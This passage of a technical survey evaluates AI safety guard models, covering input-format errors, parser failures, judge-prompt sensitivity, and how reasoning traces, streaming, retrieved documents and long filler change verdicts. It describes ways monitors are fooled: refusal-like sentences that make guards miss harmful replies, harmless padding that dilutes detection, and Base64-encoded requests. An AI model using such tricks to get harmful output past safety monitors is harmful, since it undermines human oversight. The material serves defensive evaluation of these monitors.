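Chat markup causes a less visible error. Most chat models need special tokens around each message, and software libraries usually add them automatically. WildGuard's wrapper already contains everything the model needs, so Mozilla.ai's library turns off the automatic markup. The library can run models in two ways, but WildGuard works with only one of them because the other doesn't allow the markup to be turned off.

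A developer can also make the reverse mistake and add the wrapper twice, for example by pasting Llama Guard's complete wrapper into a user message and sending it to a service that adds the wrapper itself. The guard then judges a "user message" that begins with a list including murder, child abuse and bomb-making, and it might flag the message for that reason alone.

Smaller duplications are easy to overlook. *Tutorial*, by the Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC, has code that turns a conversation into a fully marked-up string and then tokenizes it with default settings. With many tokenizers, this adds a second start-of-text token. The extra token probably has little effect, but it makes the input differ from the training format, and reading the conversation won't reveal the difference.

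### A message with no role

Llama Guard 3's wrapper has two roles, User and Agent. The chat format in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation has four: system, user, assistant and ipython (for tool output). A developer who uses Llama Guard to check a Llama 3.1 agent therefore has no label for system messages or tool output.

How tool messages are handled depends on the software around Llama Guard 3, since Meta doesn't document its template rejecting them outright. Cloudflare's hosted version, documented in *llama-guard-3-8b*, requires roles to alternate between user and assistant, which leaves no place for a tool role. Code in Meta's llama-stack software, shown in *Add more debugging logs to when llama guard fails*, stops with an error when two neighbouring messages have the same role. This check would allow a single tool message between two agent messages but reject two tool outputs in a row.

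Relabelling the tool output doesn't solve the problem. If the developer labels it as the agent's, it follows the agent's own tool call and triggers the error. The software accepts it if it's labelled as the user's, but then an instruction planted on a web page looks like a request from the user.

Four of the five agent guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested take a tool name and arguments as separate fields, and the guards' software rejects an action described in prose without running the model. One of the four, ShieldAgent, also has no field for the agent's stated reasoning. Evaluators often work around such limits by putting several kinds of message into one slot. *RePolicy* (2026), for example, put all agent and environment turns in WildGuard's response slot.

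### Output that the parser cannot read

A guard can output the right verdict and still fail if the software misreads it. For example, LuisVasquezBSC found that Llama Guard 3 outputs line breaks before "safe" or "unsafe", so code that takes the probability of "unsafe" from the first output token measures the wrong position. The tutorial adds the line breaks to the end of the prompt so that the next token has to be the verdict.

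Output formats also differ between guards. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No", where "Yes" means the text breaks the policy. WildGuard writes three labelled lines. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a two-category parser must assign to one of its categories. A parser that searches for the string "safe" will also find it inside "unsafe".

The way unreadable output is handled changes the measured operating point. Suppose a guard judges 100 unsafe messages, flags 70, passes 15 and produces 15 outputs that the parser can't read. Recall is 85% if the system blocks the unreadable cases and 70% if it lets them through. If the evaluator drops them, recall is 70 out of 85, or 82%. Mozilla.ai's library blocks when WildGuard's verdict is missing, which prevents harmful text from getting through but adds false alarms on safe messages.

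### Five guards in seven wrappers

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the wrapper matters by running five guards on 1,445 prompts (935 harmful and 510 harmless) and repeating the test with seven wrappers. Six wrappers were modelled on the formats of particular guards, and the seventh was a minimal generic instruction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

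| Guard | Own wrapper | Best wrapper | Worst wrapper | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 86.8 (ShieldGemma) | 85.8 (own) | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 82.3 (ShieldGemma) | 81.1 (own) | 1.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.2 | 62.4 (ShieldGemma) | 59.1 (Nemotron, PromptGuard) | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 61.1 (Granite) | 54.3 (ShieldGemma) | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 69.3 (PromptGuard) | 48.6 (generic) | 20.7 |

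None of the five guards did best in its own wrapper, and two did worst in it, but for most the best wrapper's advantage is small enough to be noise. Young also ran each guard with its own prompt in the main part of the study, and those scores differ from these by 0.1 to 0.8 points. So running the same guard twice can change its accuracy almost as much as switching among seven wrappers changed Qwen3Guard's. Only ShieldGemma-2B clearly did better outside its own wrapper, gaining 6.1 points from a borrowed one.

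Even that gain may come from ShieldGemma-2B flagging more prompts overall, rather than getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because 64.7% of the prompts are harmful, a classifier that flagged every prompt would reach that accuracy, which is higher than ShieldGemma-2B's in five of the seven wrappers. In the main test it caught only 44.9% of harmful prompts and passed 94.3% of harmless ones, so a wrapper that made it flag more of both could raise its accuracy on this mix. Young reports only accuracy for each wrapper, so the results don't show whether the gain came from a shifted threshold or better detection.

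Young takes the stability of Qwen3Guard and Granite as a sign that they learned what harm is and not just a prompt format. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the software added each guard's own wrapper automatically. The borrowed instructions would then have ended up inside the wrapper instead of replacing it, and the guard would have received much the same question each time.

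### Guards that answered the prompt

Young's parser could not read a verdict in between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs in the wrapper test. If the scoring counted these as errors, Nemotron's accuracy in its own wrapper was between 69% and 76% on the readable outputs, not 60.4%.

Some guards replied to the prompt as a chatbot would. Young found this in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a smaller relative of the Granite model in the table. When one prompt asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, the Granite guard wrote an article announcing that coffee makes people immortal. The percentages are approximate because Young searched automatically for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand.

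Young attributes the behaviour to the guards having started as general chat models, and considers it a new kind of jailbreak because the guard itself produces the harmful text. The danger is limited in a normal deployment, because the software looks for a verdict and has no reason to show the guard's output to the user. The more practical risk is that a system treats an output without a verdict as safe.

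Young's setup may also have caused some of these replies. Young wrote model-specific system prompts and a rule-based parser that fell back on keywords when it found no standard verdict. NVIDIA's documented format puts the message after an explicit instruction to rate it. If Young's setup instead sent the message as an ordinary user turn, the input looked much like normal chat, so a chat reply would be unsurprising. The 13.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often Nemotron would reply this way in NVIDIA's format.

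A low score in the study doesn't always indicate a wrapper problem. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of Young's harmful prompts, but most of those prompts were jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 28.9% of jailbreaks in Fomin's separate test.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

LLM judges have no native wrapper, so whoever writes the prompt decides what the judge receives. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 had the same definition of harm and output format. Six had the judge assess a reply claim by claim, and six had it assess the reply as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, which made four types of prompt, each in three wordings.

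The judge then used each prompt to assess six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of this variation came from wording alone. Prompts of the same type differed by up to 20.1 points on the same replies, while claim-by-claim and overall assessment differed by about 3 points on average.

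The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. This definition fits instructions for a cyberattack much better than it fits a paraphrased novel, so it left unclear which copyright responses the judge should label harmful. Small changes in wording seem to matter most in such unclear cases.

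Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. Zhang also excluded the 4.6% of outputs that the parser couldn't read.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested two smaller prompt changes on four general-purpose models and three benchmarks, for a total of 12 model-benchmark combinations. Hu measured whether each model mainly raised false alarms or mainly missed harmful content. Rewording the policy preserved this tendency in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the two answer letters, so that "A" no longer stood for "flag", reversed it in four, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

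The letter swap changes only the wrapper, leaving the policy and the text the same, yet it could turn a judge that flags too much into one that flags too little. The measure is coarse, though, because a model's error rates could also have changed substantially in the other combinations without changing which error was more common.

### Comparing guards fairly

A guard's rank in a published comparison can depend on the wrapper used. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-2B came third of the five guards in its own wrapper and last in the generic one, where it scored 14.6 points lower. A benchmark that gave every guard the generic instruction would understate ShieldGemma-2B's performance and barely affect Qwen3Guard's, so using the same input for all guards doesn't make the comparison fair.

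Some evaluators avoid this problem. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each of their five specialised guards with its authors' own prompt and parser. *AgentDoG* (2026) used separate templates for the guards it compared, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. Hu scored each guard by the probabilities of its own two answer words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", which avoids most parsing errors.

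Others change the wrapper on purpose. A different paper called *TRACE* (2026), on attacks spread over several turns, used Llama Guard 3 as a baseline but rewrote the turn instruction. The new version told the guard to consider where the whole conversation was heading, and to call a harmless-looking message unsafe if it was leading towards harm. This adaptation is reasonable for such attacks, but it changes the task, since Meta trained the guard to answer a narrower question. The result applies to the adapted guard, and the released one might do better or worse.

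Running every guard in its native wrapper makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that each guard performs at its best. ShieldGemma-2B, for example, scored higher in a borrowed wrapper. Comparing a guard fairly with an LLM judge is harder because the judge's score depends heavily on the prompt, as it did with Fomin's four judge prompts.

The same caution applies to comparing one model's scores across benchmarks when the policy is part of the prompt. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for the first and a short prompt it wrote by hand for the second, so some of the difference may come from the policy text rather than the messages.

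## User messages, model replies, reasoning and raw text

The task line in a guard's wrapper names the message to judge, but the guard may still base its verdict on a different one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) shows why a reply can be ambiguous without the request: "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for. But when the guard sees both messages, it has to work out whether the harm lies in the request or in the reply.

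| Request | Reply | Request is | Reply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the customer list to a private address | Explains how to export it unnoticed | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The same | Refuses | Unsafe | Safe |
| Summarise this month's orders | Lists customers' home addresses | Safe | Unsafe |
| The same | Gives totals by product | Safe | Safe |

A guard that classifies a request x estimates P(unsafe | x), while one that classifies a reply r estimates P(unsafe | x, r). If the second guard ignores r, it gives every reply to the same request the same score. It would then be right in the first and last rows and wrong in the middle two, so it could still do well on a test set with few cases like those.

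The policy can also differ between requests and replies. Qwen, for example, applies its "jailbreak" category only to requests, so a reply to a jailbreak counts as unsafe only if its own content is unsafe.

### Blank replies in the 2024 calibration study

In 2024, some widely used guards relied heavily on the request when judging a reply. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced each reply with a single space, and had three versions of Llama Guard judge the reply. A blank reply can't be harmful, so the probability of "safe" should have been close to 100%. The table shows the average probability of "safe", in percent, and includes a separate test in which the request was also blank.

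| Guard | Blank request | Safe requests | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1 | 62.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 62.9 | 16.4 |

Llama Guard 3 gave blank replies to unsafe requests an average probability of "safe" of 16.4%, so it must have given at least two thirds of them a probability below 50%. The test is artificial, since blank replies are rare in guards' training data and the request was the only text available to classify. It shows that the request can determine the verdict when the reply is blank, but not how much the request affects the verdict alongside a normal reply.

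The main part of the study measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. Average calibration error on replies ranged from 11.4 points for MD-Judge to 28.0 for a HarmBench classifier, and several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On jailbreaks, the error was generally larger for requests than for replies. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a jailbreak makes the request look very different from normal user input, while the reply it produces looks more ordinary.

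They also tried to correct the guards' confidence without retraining. Contextual calibration rescales a guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input. It lowered the average error on requests for five of six guards but raised it on replies for seven of nine, including MD-Judge, whose error rose from 11.4 to 33.3 points. A correction that works on requests may therefore not work on replies. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a guard's probabilities by one factor, lowered the error on replies for eight of nine guards.

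Results also depended on which model had written the reply. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 60.0% on replies from Llama 2 and 91.2% on replies from Starling. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's replies generalise poorly to other models. That may be part of the reason, but even an equally accurate guard would have a lower F1 on Llama 2's replies if Llama 2 refused more often than Starling, because fewer of its replies would be unsafe.

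### One request, two replies

Lenin and colleagues found a similar fault in a streaming guard they had trained, which scores a reply after every token so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. They tested it on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The guard classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each reply would get 25% of pairs right, while a guard that judged only the request would get none, because it would give both replies the same verdict.

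The likely cause is the training data, in which 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token. The guard therefore had to learn to output "unsafe" when it had seen little of the reply and the request was the best evidence available. Relying on the request also causes false alarms, because the guard flags a refusal or an educational answer as soon as it begins.

To correct this, Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 further replies aimed at the guard's errors. Half of these were safe, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. They trained the guard again on the new replies and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 on six reply benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the second round also gave the guard 22% more training data.

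### Refusal wording in a harmful reply

A guard that takes the reply into account can still rely on the wrong part of it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tests this by adding one refusal-like sentence to a harmful reply and leaving the rest unchanged, so the correct label is still "unsafe". The edit adds words, so it isn't strictly a format shift.

The study covers nine guards from six families. It tests each guard on 282 harmful replies from the WildGuardTest dataset, placing three refusal-like sentences and, as a control, three neutral ones before each reply, one at a time. In the table, a reply counts as lost if the guard flagged the original but passed it with at least one of the three sentences in front. All figures are percentages of the 282 replies. The last column shows the losses after a repair described below.

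| Guard | Caught originally | Lost, neutral wording | Lost, refusal wording | Lost, refusal wording, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4 | 0.7 | 37.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1 | 5.0 | 21.7 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 64.2 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 62.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
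| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2-8B | 71.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | 64.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | – |

WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful replies it had previously caught, and one of the three sentences was enough to cause all of those misses. Adding a refusal-like sentence at the end of a reply, rather than the start, also had this effect. On a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, it made WildGuard miss 59.4% of the harmful replies it had caught and the small Llama Guard 3 miss 39.1%. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

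Refusal wording sometimes flips a guard's harm verdict because the guard misclassifies the whole reply as a refusal, but this explains only some of the flips. Five of the guards also output a separate verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. When refusal wording flipped the harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed in 61.6% of cases for WildGuard but only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

Imbalanced training data probably explains much of the effect. In WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. This imbalance arises easily because developers often collect safe replies from safety-tuned models, which refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training, which don't. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 data, which adds 5,200 safe replies that do more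 than refuse, for example by explaining a risk or offering other help. Refusal wording affected these guards hardly more than neutral wording did.

The evidence for this cause comes from comparing guards that also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Retraining one guard on a balanced set would be a stronger test. The training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard isn't public.

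### Switching off the shortcut

The repair in the last column of the table removes parts of a guard without retraining it. It adds a switch to each attention head and feed-forward neuron in the guard, and learns which ones to turn off. The components left on must reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and those turned off, run on their own, must reproduce the errors caused by refusal wording. For most guards, the method used 300 harmful replies with refusal wording that the guard had misclassified, plus 150 ordinary replies to preserve its normal behaviour.

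Turning off between 0.7% and 8.6% of components cut the average loss across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average F1 on unaltered replies fell only from 75.3 to 75.0, and the guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%. However, when the method could turn off only neurons, WildGuard's losses fell to zero but its F1 dropped from 75.9 to 41.6.

The repair also worked when the refusal wording came in the middle or at the end of a reply, and on two other datasets. However, the tests used the same three sentences as the repair, so they don't show how well it works against other wordings. The two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, still had the largest losses after the repair.

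### Reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. A trace can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. In one example from *TRACE*, the benchmark for reasoning models, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do it in its reasoning and then declines to help.

The benchmark has 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, and 5,000 combinations of request, reasoning and final answer. Four models, two of them edited to suppress refusals, wrote the reasoning and answers. Each of the 18 guards judged the request alone, the request with the reasoning, and the request with the final answer. The table gives F1 in percent for some of the guards. The PolyGuard in the table is a guard model, not the benchmark with a similar name discussed below. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe cases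 in each column.

| Guard | Request | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
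| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on requests and worst on reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the F1 measure, because 57% of requests were unsafe but only 46% of reasoning traces were. For a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, this difference would lower F1 by about 2 points, far less than WildGuard's drop of 27 points. It has less effect on the comparison between reasoning and final answers, where the share of unsafe cases was nearly the same.

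Even so, this doesn't isolate the effect of format, because a reasoning trace and a final answer are different texts with separate labels. A trace that considers a harmful plan before rejecting it is also harder to label. Three language models voted on the labels, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation.

Training on reasoning traces may help, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen included traces from several reasoning models in Qwen3Guard's training data. On Qwen's own hand-labelled test of reasoning and answers, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 84.0, about the same as its average on reply benchmarks. WildGuard scored 71.4 and Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3. On the reasoning traces in *TRACE*, however, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 8 points lower than on final answers. The drop doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with other models' writing, because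 Qwen3Guard-8B scored about the same on traces from Qwen models (75.6) and Google's Gemma models (76.1). WildGuard's score did depend on the source, with 55.7 on Qwen traces and 66.8 on Gemma traces.

The benchmark also includes requests that attackers had encoded, for example in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these requests, F1 fell to 43.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 4.6 for PolyGuard-8B and zero for WildGuard. However, some of the labels may be wrong. The encoded requests all came from a collection of harmful prompts, yet both sizes of ShieldGemma scored exactly 47.3, which is what a guard that flagged everything would score if only 31% of the requests were labelled unsafe. The models that voted on the labels may have failed to decode many of the requests.

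### Statements, conversations and raw completions

Guards also have to judge text that isn't part of a chat. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of over 100,000 examples that includes plain statements, questions, instructions and conversations. It compares formats in two areas, code generation and cybersecurity, after excluding five of the 19 guards for very poor performance. Of the remaining 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single statements or instructions in code generation, and 13 did in cybersecurity. The average gain was just over 5 points.

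Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra context in a conversation, where the user's intent emerges over several turns. The guards may also have done better because conversations look more like their training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the conversations had a different layout and also contained more evidence of harm. For some guards, subject mattered much more than format. Llama Guard 3-8B, for example, had an F1 of 81.6 on cybersecurity and 13.8 on code.

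Raw completions are a harder case because they may involve no user or assistant. A base model, which has not had chat training, continues whatever text it receives. Suppose it continues half a company memo with a list of customers' home addresses. A deployer could put the whole memo in the guard's user slot, but the guard would then judge it as a request. The deployer could instead put the first half in the user slot and the continuation in the reply slot, or leave the user slot empty. Each choice gives the guard a different input and may change what it judges.

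There is little direct evidence on how well guards judge such text. Qwen used base models to write unsafe replies for Qwen3Guard's training data, because safety-tuned models rarely produce them. But these were replies to requests, and Qwen doesn't report Qwen3Guard's accuracy on them separately.

Liu and colleagues' tests of blank inputs are indirect evidence that an empty user slot is risky. When both the request and the reply were blank, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for one version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard to 99.2% for Llama Guard 2, so guards have very different defaults when the expected text is missing. In a related test on requests, replacing an input of one space with the word "unsafe" lowered the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%. Short fragments without context could produce similar swings.

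### Replies that are still being written

Most guards judge a finished reply, but by then the user may already have read it. A system can check earlier by sending the guard the reply so far. *SentGuard* (2026) describes the timing of checks as a schedule, ranging from a check after every token to a single check of the finished reply. *SentGuard* itself checks after each sentence.

According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), training a guard on complete replies and then using it on partial ones lowers its accuracy. The paper describes a monitor trained on 29,000 request–reply pairs with detailed labels inside each reply. This monitor reached an average F1 above 0.95 across the harmful and harmless classes after seeing, on average, 18% of a reply.

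Guards that read partial replies can also differ in what they predict. An answer that begins "you would first need" could continue as a refusal, a general overview or a dangerous procedure. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast whether the finished reply will be harmful, while Qwen's streaming guard looks for the first token at which the reply has already become unsafe. The same opening can be unsafe by the first criterion and safe by the second, so switching between them is a task shift.

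Qwen's results suggest that streaming can reduce a guard's performance only slightly. Average F1 on English replies was 83.9 for the 8-billion-parameter guard that classifies whole replies and 81.1 for the streaming version. For the smallest models, it was 82.0 and 79.2. The gap was wider on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 8-billion-parameter model's best score there fell from 93.7 to 88.9, perhaps because the start of a reply provides little evidence that an alarming request is harmless. The two versions also produce their verdicts differently, so the gap isn't due to partial text alone.

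Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. When *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guards, it counts a reply as flagged if the guard triggers at any point. A guard with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token would flag 39% of safe 500-token replies if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a single high score is still weak evidence. Qwen's guard therefore flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row. Lenin and colleagues use a similar rule with a threshold of 0.70, but also let a single token trigger the guard if it scores at least 0.975, because a harmful reply may be only one token long.

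Qwen also measured whether its guard triggers in the right place. In 813 replies, people marked the first sentence that was unsafe or controversial, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 outputs that included reasoning.

Stopping harmful answers early doesn't prove that a guard is judging the answers. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically only 7% of the way through, at a threshold chosen for early detection rather than few false alarms. Harmful answers are often recognizable from the first sentence or two. But a guard that judged only the request would also stop early, and it would stop refusals and safe answers to the same requests just as quickly. Matched pairs like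 those of Lenin and colleagues can distinguish a guard that judges the answer from one that judges only the request.

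## Retrieved documents and long inputs

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds the passages in a collection that are most relevant to the user's question and puts them into the prompt. The language model then receives one long message, often with an instruction first, followed by the numbered passages and the question.

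A guard can judge the whole assembled prompt, including any retrieved documents. Suppose an employee asks an assistant how to copy the customer list without anyone noticing, and the search program puts five pages of the staff handbook before the question. A guard that runs before the search receives only the question. A guard that runs after the search receives five harmless pages followed by the question, all in the user slot, because the assembled prompt has the role "user".

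### Five guards and five Wikipedia passages

She et al. measured how often added passages change a guard model's verdict. They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and used a keyword search to find five English Wikipedia passages for each. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models classified each question twice, once alone and once with the passages.

On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped. The rate ranged from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Most flips (72% on average) were for the worse, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

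In the test on replies, eight language models answered the RAG prompts, producing 54,179 replies. Each guard judged each reply twice, once after the bare question and once after the question with its passages. The two verdicts differed 8.4% of the time, with a range of 5% to 15%. The replies had no safety labels, so She and colleagues read 150 of the flips, 30 for each guard, and found that 64% were for the worse. The share was 33% for Llama Guard 3 and 80% for Llama Guard 4, but 30 flips per guard is a small sample.

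A guard that was stable on questions was not always stable on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable of the five on questions and the least stable on replies. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on questions but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies. A deployer who uses one guard for both questions and replies therefore has to test it on both.

The wrapper in these tests used the Llama Guard layout but listed 16 category names that differ from Meta's. Guards may make less confident predictions for unfamiliar categories, so the flip rates could differ somewhat under each guard's own policy.

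### From flips to missed requests

When every case is harmful, a simple formula turns the flip rate into a change in the miss rate. Let F be the flip rate and p the share of flips that are for the worse. Each flip for the worse adds a miss, and each of the others removes one, so

change in miss rate = F·p − F·(1 − p) = F·(2p − 1)

For Llama Guard 4, F is 0.24 and p is 0.90, so the detection rate would fall by 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.192, or about 19 percentage points. Out of 1,000 harmful questions, adding the passages would change 240 verdicts. The guard would miss 216 questions it had caught before and catch 24 it had missed, so it would catch 192 fewer overall.

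The formula applies to one guard at a time. Using the five guards' averages (10.9% and 72%) gives a rise of 4.8 points, not the measured 7.3, because the guard with the most flips also had the highest share of flips for the worse. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of the average rise. The other four guards' miss rates rose by about 4 points on average.

### How many documents, and which ones

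One passage caused many of the flips, and further passages added few. On replies, the flip rate rose most for the smaller gpt-oss model, from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. She et al. conclude that the number of documents is probably not the main cause of the instability.

That conclusion rests on the flip rate, which counts changes for the better and for the worse alike. Between one passage and ten, the share of question flips that were for the worse rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. If a guard's flip rate stayed at 20% while that share rose from 55% to 95%, the net increase in misses would grow from 2 percentage points to 18. Extra documents can therefore cause many more misses without causing many more flips.

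The passages' relevance had a modest effect that varied by guard. When five random passages replaced the relevant ones, verdicts on questions flipped less often for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more often for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more often for Llama Guard 2. On replies, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guard except the larger gpt-oss model. Passages on the same subject as the question may be harder to ignore. Searching by meaning instead of keywords also lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

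### Harmless questions and the pull towards "safe"

She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from two benchmarks. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but this time only a third of the flips created a false alarm, while the rest corrected one. Applying the same formula to these averages suggests that the false-positive rate fell by about 5 percentage points.

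The passages made guards miss more harmful questions and block fewer harmless ones. The researchers call this a benign-context bias and suggest two possible causes. Guards may associate informative, encyclopaedic text with safe content, or more complicated input may make their predictions less certain, and they may default to "safe" in that case.

The passages make verdicts less predictable as well as biasing them towards "safe". Around 30% of the flips in both sets went towards "unsafe", creating new false alarms on harmless questions and catching harmful ones that had been missed. A bias towards "safe" could not cause these flips. The bias is much weaker on replies. Of 200 flips that She and colleagues read, including 50 on replies to harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

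### More reasoning and clearer instructions

She and her colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped much. The first was to let the gpt-oss models reason for longer. The smaller model then used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. The larger model's flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies, but its miss rate on questions was still higher with the passages than without them.

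The second remedy was a new prompt, with a warning that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and an instruction to ignore them and classify only the actual request or reply. Flip rates fell for three of the five guards on questions and for all five on replies. However, on questions the share of flips that were for the worse rose for four guards, which can cancel the benefit of fewer flips. For example, a flip rate of 10% with 70% of flips for the worse adds 4 points to the miss rate, the same as a flip rate of 8% with 75% for the worse.

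For questions, a simpler option is to send the guard the user's question before the software adds anything to it. Documents that outsiders can write to then need a separate check, because they may contain planted instructions. Replies are harder to separate from the documents, because a reply may refer to a passage in them.

### Text guards on inputs of up to 32,768 words

Some guards now receive inputs much longer than RAG prompts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short texts with known labels inside Wikipedia filler and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guard setups, counting the strict and loose modes of Qwen3Guard separately. Average recall on unsafe texts fell from 76% to 25%. The table gives recall in percent for six of the guards.

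| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

The share of safe texts that the guards passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and 11 of the 15 setups passed more safe texts at the greatest length than at the smallest. Parsing failures account for part of WildGuard's sharp decline. At 32,768 words, the parser couldn't read 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs, and Chen and colleagues counted each of those as an error.

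A longer input has more text in total, and the harmful part makes up a smaller share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set in which copies of the harmful text filled the whole input. Recall fell from 85% to 68% on this set, compared with a drop of 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore comes from the smaller share of harmful text, and a smaller part from length itself.

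Measurements inside six of the guards support this. As the input grew, each guard's attention to the harmful text when it gave its verdict fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler and left only the harmful text and the wrapper visible, recall on inputs of 8,192 words or more rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Adding filler mattered more than what kind of filler it was. Across the six guards, recall fell by 41 points when the filler was real chat conversations, 35 when it was source code and 33 when it was Chinese Wikipedia. The effect therefore doesn't require an encyclopaedic style, which counts against the first of the two causes She and colleagues proposed.

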